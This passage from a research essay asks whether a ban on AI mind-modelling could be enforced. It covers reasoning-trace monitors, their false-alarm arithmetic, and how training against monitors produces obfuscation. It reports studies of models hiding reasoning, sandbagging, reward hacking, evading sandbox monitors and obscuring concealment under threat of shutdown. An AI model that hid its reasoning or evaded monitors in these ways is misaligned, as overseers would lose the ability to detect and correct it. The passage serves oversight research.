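where $h$ is the record of observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$. It then runs the most probable programs and combines their predictions. In a simple grid world, ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as other people did. People were still better at anticipating some behaviour directed at a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

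Whether such a program models a mind depends on what is in it. Noor's program might be "fill the pitcher, then pour". This correctly predicts that she will pour after a swap she didn't see, but wrongly predicts the same after a swap she did see. To get both right, the program has to keep track of the last milk she saw in the pitcher, which amounts to tracking her belief. Jha and colleagues similarly argue that if a belief is a disposition to act, their own method infers beliefs by inferring a person's internal states and the rules for moving between them.

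### Profiles that last between conversations

The inference may also have happened days earlier. Many assistants store information about their users, including what the users think and feel. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, cites an entry recording a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions.

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* distinguishes memories users have asked ChatGPT to save from insights it gathers from their past chats. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that ChatGPT now turns these insights into a prose profile of each user, which it updates in the background without being asked. An assistant that reads this profile at the start of a conversation has the results of mind-modelling in its prompt, even if it does none during the conversation.

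### Asking a second model

A model under a ban could also consult one without a ban, much as Yudkowsky feared a genie might build subordinate agents. *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with this structure, although neither of its models was restricted. One agent writes software, and the other models the user, keeping complete records of past sessions, an analysis of each session and an overall profile. When the coding agent is unsure what the user wants, it sends a question and the current session to the second agent, which searches its records and replies with suggestions.

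The researchers tested this on 500 vague requests from simulated users with different habits and preferences. With Claude Sonnet 4, the coding agent solved 59.7% of the tasks when it could consult the second agent and 18.1% when it could not, though the paper's introduction gives these figures as 57.4% and 13.5%. In a separate study, 17 professional developers accepted 86% of the second agent's suggestions in full or in part. The second agent can also run on a less powerful model, since GPT-5 nano in that role brought the success rate to 38% in a smaller test, at about two cents per session.

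This is good evidence that one model can use another's conclusions about a person. It also suggests the first model may not need to represent the person's mind to do so. For example, a coding agent can follow a suggestion such as "add tests for the new function" as an ordinary instruction, even though the suggestion reflects what the user wants.

### What a log would contain

Suppose engineers record everything that passes between a restricted model and its outside help. For Noor's story, the messages might look like this.

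| Outside help | What the model sends | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Belief graph | The story and the question | A shorter story and "What is in the pitcher?" |
| Bayesian program | What Noor did, and perhaps estimated probabilities | "Oat milk: 95%" |
| Program of Noor's behaviour | A record of her actions at first, then only the current scene | "Pours the milk" |
| Stored profile | A search for Noor's name | "Rarely rechecks a pitcher" |
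| Second model | A question and the conversation so far | "Tell Noor about the swap before she pours" |

None of the replies contains a word such as "thinks" or "believes". The requests can reveal more, but once ROTE has written a program for someone, it can rerun that program without calling the language model, so a later request might contain only a description of the café. To find the mind-modelling, engineers would need records from inside the tool, such as Noor's graph, the list of possible beliefs or the second model's reasoning trace.

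Such records may be hard to get from a service that someone else runs. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, compared what they had stored about users with what users could see. In one test, the visible memory pages showed 39.8% of the personal attributes for ChatGPT, 25.3% for Claude and none for Gemini or Copilot. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may not include everything the memory system can draw on. The companies' engineers can presumably see more than users, but a ban that relied on the visible pages would miss much of what the assistants store.

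### Does the whole system model minds?

If a program works out Noor's belief and the network only reads "oat milk", it isn't obvious that the AI has modelled her mind. Philosophers have discussed a similar question about people. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the head.

Their best-known example is about Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Inga, who doesn't have the disease, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because his notebook plays the same role as her memory.

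Clark and Chalmers argue in "The Extended Mind" that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head. This became known as the parity principle. They don't extend it to everything a person might look up. Otto's notebook qualifies because he uses it constantly, can get at it easily, trusts it without checking, and accepted the information when he wrote it down.

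Van Duijn and colleagues compare the notebook to the external storage of AI agents, and point out that an ability missing from a model may exist in the larger system around it. By the parity principle, a belief graph that an agent consults automatically would be part of its thinking, because we would call the same steps mind-modelling if they took place in the network. A single question to an outside service is a weaker case, since the agent may not have regular access to the service or rely on its answers.

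Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, leading critics of this view, object that it confuses being connected to a process with being part of it. Otto's notebook affects his thinking, but so does his coffee, which isn't part of his mind. They also argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only because people give it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning of their own. Defenders agree that a mere connection isn't enough, and reply that they count the notebook because of the job it does. If Adams and Aizawa are right, an agent with a belief graph uses a mind-modelling tool but doesn't itself model minds.

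This argument matters little for a ban. An AI that can predict how its programmers will react to a message can manipulate them, wherever the prediction comes from. And if a simulation of a person could be detailed enough to be conscious, running it on a different server wouldn't change that. Designers can still use the parity principle as a test, by imagining the tool's calculation taking place inside the network and asking whether the ban was meant to stop it.

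### Looking up a fact and drawing a conclusion

A ban on every use of information about people would be far too broad. An assistant can check when Noor's shift ends without modelling her mind. It can even retrieve a record of her mental state without inferring anything about her, if the record is simply something she said, such as a message in which she wrote "I think the pitcher has oat milk".

The two differ in whether the answer goes beyond what someone recorded. Engineers could test this by changing the story so that Noor sees the swap. A tool that infers her belief should then switch its answer from oat milk to almond milk, while a tool that only looks up her message will return the same words until someone edits the record. Steele and colleagues found a similar contrast inside models between derived and stated beliefs.

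In tests by Zhou and colleagues, access to recorded facts wasn't enough. They let one version of the coding agent search the raw records of past sessions, without a second agent to interpret them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. The simulated users rated the same model 2.26 out of 5 with no history, 2.32 with the raw records and 3.29 with the second agent. The second agent also meant the coding agent didn't have to read long histories, so inference may not explain the whole gap.

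Stored conclusions are harder to classify. The entry "Noor rarely rechecks a pitcher" looks the same whether her manager wrote it down or a model inferred it from watching her. Retrieving it is a lookup, but if a model inferred it, the mind-modelling took place when the model wrote the entry. *Mind Modeling* (2026) proposes building assistants that keep explicit hypotheses about users' beliefs, goals and emotions, and revise them as evidence accumulates. Each revision is a new inference, even if no user has asked a question. A log of retrievals would miss these inferences, so engineers would also need to know who or what wrote each entry, when, and from what evidence.

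## What can a monitor of reasoning traces see, and what does silence show?

A trace monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads reasoning traces and flags specified content. Engineers could use one to enforce an external ban by having it flag traces in which a model works out what someone believes. They would have to decide which sentences count as such reasoning and what to conclude when the monitor flags nothing.

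### Which sentences should it flag?

Some mind-modelling is much more worrying than the rest. A monitor could sort what a model writes about Noor's café into four classes.

| Class | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Restating a request | "The customer wants oat milk." |
| Attributing a belief | "Noor thinks the pitcher holds oat milk." |
| Attributing a belief about a belief | "The coworker thinks Noor knows about the swap." |
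| Using a belief to influence someone | "Noor trusts the labels, so if the carton says oat she'll pour it." |

No published monitor seems to use this scale. Restating a request takes almost no inference, while attributing a belief about a belief takes a lot. The influence class is defined by purpose rather than by the amount of inference, so a trace that contains only a simple belief can fall into it. Engineers who mainly fear that an AI will manipulate its programmers could forbid influence and allow the other classes. If they fear that a model of a person might itself be conscious, the scale helps less, because it doesn't measure how detailed the model is.

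A broad rule against mind-modelling would flag almost every trace an assistant writes, because mind-modelling includes working out what someone wants, and reasoning models habitually begin with a phrase such as "the user wants a shorter email". Searching for such phrases wouldn't separate restated requests from guesses about unexpressed desires. "The user wants a shorter email" restates a request if the user asked for one, but "the user wants me to say the essay is good" may be a guess about a desire that nobody expressed. If the model goes on to plan its praise accordingly, it is using that guess to influence the user. The monitor has to compare the trace with the prompt to tell whether the user made the request.

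A monitor also has to recognise mind-modelling that contains no mental words, such as "last contents Noor saw: oat milk". This requires a good theory of mind, so engineers couldn't impose the same ban on the monitor.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose the engineers forbid only influence, and 1% of traces contain it. Their monitor catches 90% of those traces and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 traces, 100 contain the forbidden content and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. The probability that a flag is right is therefore

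$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 0.15.$$

About 85% of the flags are mistakes, because innocent traces are so much more common than forbidden ones. Catching every forbidden trace would raise the share of correct flags only from about 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise that share to 65%, so the engineers should work on false alarms first.

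A second monitor could check each flag. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 77% of the flags it confirmed would be correct, but the pair would miss 19 of the 100 forbidden traces instead of 10. Two language models would probably misread the same ambiguous phrases, so the gain would be smaller.

A 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic for a category this vague. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) compared their monitor's verdicts with human verdicts on 120 traces. The two differed about one time in eight, even though the monitor had been told exactly which influence to look for.

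A monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a system can have the model try again after an alarm if a second attempt takes few resources. Retrying works for occasional misbehaviour, but it works less well if the task itself calls for the forbidden reasoning, since a model that has to predict what Noor will do may write about her belief on every attempt.

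The monitor leaves 9,415 traces unflagged, and only ten of them contain forbidden content. This is reassuring only about what the model wrote down.

### Talk of being tested

Companies already check traces for talk of being tested, which can include guesses about what the testers intend. This is the closest thing to mind-modelling that they look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's most capable models, uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It calls this "oversight gaming" when the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure.

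These categories distinguish having a thought from using it, much as the scale above distinguishes attributing a belief from exploiting it. The distinction was evidently hard to explain, because OpenAI revised the section six days after publishing it and added sample traces to illustrate it.

Models can mention being tested so often that a monitor learns little from the mention alone. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

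Different subtypes of evaluation awareness can also be associated with opposite behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a 2026 study of the open model Qwen3-32B, distinguishes traces in which the model treats a request as a test of its ability from those in which it treats the request as a test of its limits. The study reports that the model complied more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, by 24 to 46 percentage points depending on how the researchers steered it.

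To test whether the written remarks caused the difference, the researchers inserted openings of each kind into traces that hadn't mentioned a test. Ten of the eleven openings shifted compliance in the expected direction. So a developer could reduce total test talk without changing the part that matters for safety. Similarly, if a ban on mind-modelling led a model to stop writing "the user wants", the monitor's count would fall steeply even if the model planned to influence people as often as before.

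### When the words disappear

Removing every written mention of a thought may leave its effects in place. Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), using models trained to use Python type hints more often in settings that look like tests, as Hua and colleagues' model did. Whenever a trace mentioned testing, they had the model regenerate the passage until their detector found no mentions.

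The models still behaved differently in test-like settings than in matched settings that looked like ordinary use. One, from the Nemotron family, used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in the test-like settings, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model used them 65.3 points more often. A monitor searching either model's reasoning traces for mentions of tests would have found none.

Linear probes could still distinguish responses from test-like and ordinary settings. Montoya and colleagues trained the probes on examples unrelated to coding, then applied them to the cleaned-up responses to coding tasks. Given one response from each setting, the probe scored the test-like one higher 81% of the time in Nemotron and 71% in Qwen3.5, compared with 50% for guessing.

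The experiment shows that the behaviour can continue after a model stops writing that it is being tested. It doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers had trained the type-hint habit into these ones. Their detector may also have missed some indirect mentions. And a model could learn to associate a certain kind of prompt with type hints without anything like the thought "this is a test". The probes are some evidence against this last explanation, since what they learned outside coding carried over to coding.

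Another 2026 study, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, examined a model trained to behave differently during tests. Steering the model towards recognising a test changed its behaviour without a matching rise in written mentions of testing. But further experiments indicated that when the model did mention the test, the mention reinforced the change. The study also found almost no talk of testing in most of the open models it surveyed, so a monitor would have had few mentions to detect.

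For Noor, the equivalent would be to delete every sentence about what she thinks from the trace and find that the model still predicts her correctly. Information about her belief would then be shaping the answer from inside the network, where a trace monitor can't detect it.

### Influences that traces rarely mention

Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured how often this kind of silence occurs without any special training. They gave seven reasoning models a task, then repeated it with an irrelevant detail added that might sway the answer. In one case, a user booking a flight mentions that people have criticised an airline's labour practices. When the detail changed the model's choice, a monitor based on GPT-5 read the trace and judged whether the detail had influenced the choice.

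They either had the user mention the detail as an aside, or used the prompt to tell the model to act on the same detail and hide that it had done so. They also tried adding the kind of guidance a developer might write to reduce bias, such as an instruction to focus on price, timing and convenience. The table shows how often the monitor detected the influence.

| Task | As an aside | As an aside, with guidance | As an instruction to act and hide it |
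|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two everyday options | 16% | 5% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | 57% | 25% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 5% in six models, 75% in Grok 3 Mini | not tested | 60% |
| Choosing a library for a coding task | 93% | 57% | 94% |

In the multiple-choice task, the detail was a pattern in where the correct answers appeared in earlier examples. The models followed the pattern and almost never mentioned it.

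Models were more likely to reveal an influence in their reasoning traces when told to hide it than when given no such instruction. The instruction gives the model something to reason about, and that reasoning tends to appear in the trace. Most tests of trace monitors use such instructions, so Duzan and Cooper Stickland argue that the tests may overestimate how well monitors work in ordinary use.

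A belief about Noor is more like the aside. Nobody tells the model to conceal it, and a model that takes her belief into account when drafting a message to her may write the message without mentioning the belief in its trace. In the everyday choices, telling the models to stick to practical factors cut detection to 5% but barely reduced how often the detail changed their decisions. An external ban, such as an instruction not to speculate about what people believe, might likewise remove mind-modelling from the trace without much reducing it. This is only an analogy, because the details in these tests were mostly not about anyone's beliefs.

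These detection rates give a rough idea of what silence is worth. Let $M$ mean that the model relied on someone's belief, $d$ the share of such cases the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Then

$$P(M \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{P(M)(1-d)}{P(M)(1-d) + (1-P(M))(1-f)}.$$

Suppose the false-alarm rate is still 5%, and that before reading the trace, the engineers think there is a 50% chance the model relied on a belief.

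| Share of cases the monitor catches | Chance the model relied on a belief, given silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 16% | 47% |
| 51% | 34% |
| 90% | 10% |

The engineers learn nothing from an unflagged trace at the rate Duzan and Cooper Stickland found with guidance, and very little at the rate they found without it. A better monitor might get more from the same traces, and for the three Claude models the monitor had only summaries, because Anthropic doesn't release the full text. But the monitor was also told exactly what to look for, an advantage few real monitors would have.

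### How monitorable were models in late 2026?

These weaknesses matter less if models usually write down what drives their behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It describes 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some change the model's input and check whether the trace reveals the effect, as Duzan and Cooper Stickland did. Others use problems that can be solved in only a few ways and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest check whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

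The usual score multiplies the share of true cases that a monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly leaves alone:

$$g^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the overall scores for leading models in OpenAI's evaluations at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The imaginary monitor in the worked example would score 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86, even though 85% of its flags were wrong. The score doesn't depend on how rare the forbidden content is, so a good score doesn't mean a ban would be practical to enforce.

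The evidence in late 2025 was encouraging overall. OpenAI found that monitors worked much better when they read reasoning traces than when they saw only actions and answers, and that longer traces were easier to monitor. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, though it cost more to run.

Monitorability was very low on a task about sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. This result is especially relevant here because sycophancy generally requires a model to pick up on what the user thinks or wants to hear, and few other tasks in the set involve modelling a mind.

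OpenAI also found that follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" drew out more information, and that the model's reasoning trace for the follow-up revealed more than its reply. Engineers could ask whether a model had considered Noor's belief. But the question would prompt the model to think about her belief, so they would have to ask it after the model had given its original answer and discard whatever it worked out in response.

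A trace is also less trustworthy if the model can choose what appears in it. Researchers call this controllability and measure it by giving a model instructions about its trace, such as to avoid certain words, and counting how often it obeys. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 models. Models often noticed in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but continued anyway. A model that can't avoid a word on request presumably couldn't keep "Noor thinks" out of its trace either.

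These low scores may have been too reassuring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identifies limitations in such tests and warns against relying on safety assurances drawn from them. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes a version of the open model gpt-oss-20b that had more control over its traces. When it carried out a hidden side task without being told to hide anything, its monitorability score was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the original model. When it was told to hide, the score fell to 0.22. Prompts asking for transparency recovered much of the loss.

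The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability between earlier models and GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. In AISI tests included in OpenAI's system card, Astra obeyed instructions about its trace in 93% of cases, against 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its control over the trace weakened considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. AISI could generally follow Astra's reasoning, but the model wrote in a compressed style and used more phrases with no clear meaning.

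The decline made monitors less effective in OpenAI's own tests. When the company instructed both models to give wrong answers on purpose and avoid detection, a monitor that read only the trace caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. In another test, OpenAI asked Astra to attack a decoy system. Telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace made it write much less, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks.

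A monitor that also saw Astra's actions caught every attack on the decoy. Seeing actions helped much less with deliberate errors on multiple-choice questions. The first stage of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice saw the full record and caught almost none of these errors, from either model. Mind-modelling is more like a wrong answer than an attack, because it needn't involve any visible action. If Astra drafts a message that takes Noor's belief into account, the monitor may see only the message.

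OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. It adds that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The tests therefore show more about what Astra can leave out of a trace than about what it does leave out in everyday use.

AISI had expected some decline. Its report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (May 2026), drew on interviews with 25 experts. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing methods mostly work for today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode, and identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. The experts disagreed about whether future models would stop reasoning in text altogether, which would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight.

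By December, AISI was reporting that monitorability had begun to erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties they track are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, but still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being asked.

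Monitoring actions alone got harder too. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which it refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

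### Is a belief hard enough to need writing down?

The main reason for optimism is that some reasoning may have to appear in the trace, whether or not the model tends to reveal it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. A model with only the propensity could lose it if its training changed or if it detected that it was being monitored. Necessity is more reliable, because a calculation that needs more successive steps than the network's layers can perform in one pass must go through the text.

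The best evidence for this comes from one of OpenAI's tests of Astra, in which the model had to secretly solve a mathematics problem while working on an unrelated coding task. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to the full record detected this every time. Astra apparently couldn't disguise the reasoning it needed, although it could leave out reasoning it didn't need.

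Noor's belief is much less difficult than that. In Prakash and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3-70B had its answer about Carla's cup by about layer 56 of 80, so even a model that is two years old could work out a simple belief in one pass without needing all its layers. In tests by Gong and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 without built-in reasoning correctly answered 61% of questions about beliefs nested four deep, although it may have written some steps in its answer. Sobotka and colleagues could usually read hidden facts about a game more accurately from a model's activations than from its output.

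The range of problems that models can solve without writing is also growing quickly. AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems without writing that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. 凤凰网科技 reports that by December the estimate was about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for earlier models. A person would need only a few seconds to say what Noor thinks is in the pitcher, far less than the estimates for Astra or Sol.

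New designs could let models take more steps without writing any text. A looped model, for example, passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small models with four, six and eight loops. When the prompt pressured them to conceal an influence, their traces on logic, science and engineering questions became less revealing as the number of loops increased. There was little change on five other tasks.

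Without written reasoning, a model may find it harder to influence someone than to infer what they believe. A plan to win a programmer's trust over several weeks would involve many steps, and the model would probably have to keep notes. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks require this kind of planning, but they call this an open question and add that some dangerous actions need little reasoning. Flattery is one example, since a model can tell users what they want to hear in a single sentence, and OpenAI's monitors did badly on sycophancy.

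All of this concerns models whose belief representations are intact. But a model that an internal ban stops from inferring Noor's belief inside the network would have to infer it in text or with an outside tool. The more thorough the ban, the more a correct answer would depend on that external reasoning, and the more a monitor should be able to find.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland's results offer some support for this by analogy. In one version of the everyday choices, they replaced the single swaying detail with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt, which could influence the models only if they connected the facts in writing. Detection rose from 12% to 51% overall, and from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5. The monitor still missed about half of the cases overall, even though the reasoning had to be in the trace. The stronger models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, needed chains of 15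 links before writing became necessary, compared with six for the others.

Even text that a model needs to write to reach its answer doesn't have to look like mind-modelling. Korbak and colleagues warn that a trace can contain real reasoning and still leave out the incriminating part. A model banned from modelling minds internally might have to write down which events Noor saw, but then draw the final conclusion without writing it down, so the monitor would find a list of deliveries and spills.

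Engineers could still learn something from a silent trace by asking a banned model questions about false beliefs, using questions with known answers. If the model keeps answering correctly, has no outside tools, and writes nothing about what anyone saw or thinks, then either the internal ban has failed or the trace contains the belief in a form the monitor can't recognise. Replacing the trace with unrelated text of the same length would help to separate these explanations, because accuracy should fall sharply only if the trace contained the belief.

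## What happens if training penalises written mind-modelling?

Developers could use a monitor that flags written mind-modelling to train a model, by reducing the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its trace. After enough training, the flags would become rare. The model might have stopped working out what people think, or it might still do so but no longer write it down in a form the monitor recognised, which researchers call obfuscation.

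Reinforcement learning doesn't distinguish between these outcomes. The total reward for a response is

$$R = R_{\text{output}}(o) + R_{\text{trace}}(z),$$

where $o$ is the final output and $z$ is the trace. In a common method, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the training software compares each response's total with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make the above-average responses more likely, traces and outputs alike. Training therefore favours whatever raises the sum, and what the network computed along the way counts only through its effect on the text.

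### Aligned, orthogonal or in conflict

In March 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a trace reward will lead to obfuscation. Their framework compares the text that earns a high trace reward with the computation the model needs to earn a high output reward.

- The rewards are in conflict if no well-rewarded trace could truthfully describe that computation. This happens when the output reward pays for passing tests by any means and the trace reward penalises talk of cheating.
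- They are orthogonal if some well-rewarded trace could describe it. A model that earns points for writing in capital letters can still explain everything it is doing, in capitals.
- They are aligned if writing a well-rewarded trace makes the model do computations that also improve the output, as when a teacher gives marks for correct working.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model tracked a series of coin flips and reported the final state, and in the other it inserted a hidden flaw into code. They combined each task with several rewards on the reasoning trace and measured how well a monitor could still detect the relevant reasoning. Monitorability fell sharply under the rewards they had classed as in conflict with the task and stayed high under the others. A length penalty conflicted with the coin task because the model needed to write the flips down. Under that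 penalty, the model began to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence.

Conflicting rewards were also harder to raise through training. The researchers attribute this to current models' strong tendency to reason openly, which might explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation.

The essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that a reward for legible traces is roughly orthogonal to most tasks, while a penalty for talk of cheating conflicts with them. Sorting rewards this way requires knowing what computation a task needs, which is easier for coin flips than for a conversation. The framework also assumes that traces start out transparent. It mainly concerns tasks whose important steps happen in the trace, and a model may never need to write down a simple belief like Noor's.

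### A supplier and a paper cup

Suppose a model negotiates the price of oat milk for Noor's café. The supplier wrongly believes a rival has offered the café a lower price, and the model can get a better deal if it works this out. The output reward is 10 for the best price and 4 for an ordinary one, and the monitor subtracts 5 points for written mind-modelling. Suppose also that the model is slightly less effective at using the supplier's belief when it can't write about it plainly.

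| What the model does | Output | Trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the supplier's belief plainly and uses it | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Writes it in wording the monitor misses | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Uses it without writing it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Doesn't work out what the supplier believes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Plain writing would score highest without the penalty, but with it both forms of obfuscation score higher, and the behaviour the developers want scores lowest. A bigger penalty wouldn't help, because only plain writing incurs it. Developers would first need an internal ban thorough enough to prevent silent use and a monitor that understood every wording. A penalty of more than 6 points would then make it worthwhile to ignore the supplier's beliefs.

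Tutoring and persuasion create the same conflict. A tutor that can't consider what a pupil has misunderstood will usually teach worse, so a reward for good teaching favours mind-modelling whether or not the model writes it down.

Suppose the model designs a compostable coating for paper cups, and the output reward depends on how well the coating resists heat and water. In its reasoning traces, the model sometimes guesses that the engineer hopes for something cheap.

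| What the model does | Output | Trace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the chemistry and writes the guess | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Works out the chemistry and makes the guess silently | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Works out the chemistry without guessing | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training removes the written guess but doesn't reward the model for guessing silently, and the trace can still describe all the chemistry. The penalty is close to orthogonal here, but not completely, because a human engineer wrote the instructions. If the engineer left out how hot the drinks would be, guessing what they had in mind might be worth a point. Silent guessing would then score 10 and not guessing would score 9, which is a slight conflict.

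### Traces can lose information without a penalty

No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a monitor for mind-modelling. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, where a model earns reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading an agent's traces, actions and outputs was very good at flagging attempts to subvert software tests. But when OpenAI trained a model against a trace monitor, the model learned to cheat without making its intent obvious in the trace.

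Later work found that traces can become less informative even without such a penalty. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on three tasks with built-in shortcuts. In a coding task, the reward depended on two tests the model could see, and a hidden third test checked whether the solution was general. In a mathematics task, the checking software accepted any negative number as correct. In a translation task, the model converted mathematical statements into the proof-checking language Lean and was rewarded for any output that compiled, even if it was meaningless.

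In the mathematics and Lean tasks, the traces became less informative when the reward depended only on the output. The model wrote seemingly honest reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then gave an answer that exploited the shortcut. Adding a reward for traces that the monitor judged innocent made the problem worse in all three tasks. In the coding task, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

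A separate model graded the traces from 0 to 4 for coverage, or how fully they set out the reasoning behind the answer. In the coding task, the grade was 0.8 after training on the task reward alone and 1.7 after training on both rewards. The monitor had nonetheless become less accurate, so traces can evidently look more complete while becoming less useful to a monitor.

The study measures how informative a trace is by its mutual information with the output, which is how much it helps someone who has seen the prompt $x$ to predict the output. For a single response, the estimate is

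$$\hat{I}_i = \log \pi(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi(o_i \mid x, z_k),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model assigns and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the traces from its $n$ attempts at the prompt. Suppose the model's offer to the supplier has a probability of 80% after its own trace and an average of 20% across all the traces. The estimate is then $\log 4$, or about 1.4. If every trace made the offer equally likely, it would be zero.

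Anwar and colleagues proved that if a trace has mutual information $I$ with some property of the output, reading it can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. A value of 0.02, for example, limits the improvement to 20 percentage points. A trace can also be informative about the output but reveal nothing about the property the monitor checks for.

### Paying for informative traces

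The study's remedy was to add the mutual-information estimate to the reward. This kept the monitor accurate in the coding and mathematics tasks, where the model either unlearned the shortcut or never adopted it. In the Lean task, it reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

A model could earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. When a larger model was told in its prompt that the grader rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of traces that contained the answer two or more times rose from 4% to 55%. Anwar and colleagues considered this a minor problem because a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of responses and the average estimate changed little.

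Rewarding informative traces discourages leaving beliefs out, but not rewording them so that the monitor misses them. Suppose an informative trace earned another 5 points in the café negotiation. Ignoring the supplier's beliefs would then score 9, more than the 8 for using them silently. But recording them in wording the monitor missed would score 14, because the trace would still be informative.

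The theory also assumes that the monitor is looking for a property of the output, such as whether code cheats a test. Anwar and colleagues say the theory may not apply to properties of the computation itself. Whether a model worked out someone's belief is a property of the computation, and a low price for oat milk doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

A follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), used a similar reward to repair traces that were already damaged. The model initially cheated on 86% of coding problems, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating from its traces. After the repair, the model cheated on 27% of problems and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cases. The training also penalised changes in which outputs follow a given trace, to discourage the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning. Without that penalty, the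 monitor caught 55% of the cheating but wrongly flagged 20% of the other solutions, compared with 4% with the penalty.

Another model in the follow-up had learned to obfuscate its reasoning without any penalty on its traces. Reilly Haskins and colleagues had trained it on invented documents, some of which described a trace monitor and the threat of shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. The model kept denying product defects to customers, and its reasoning became harder to follow. A ban on mind-modelling might have a similar effect if a model's training data included descriptions of the ban.

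### When the reward and the instructions disagree

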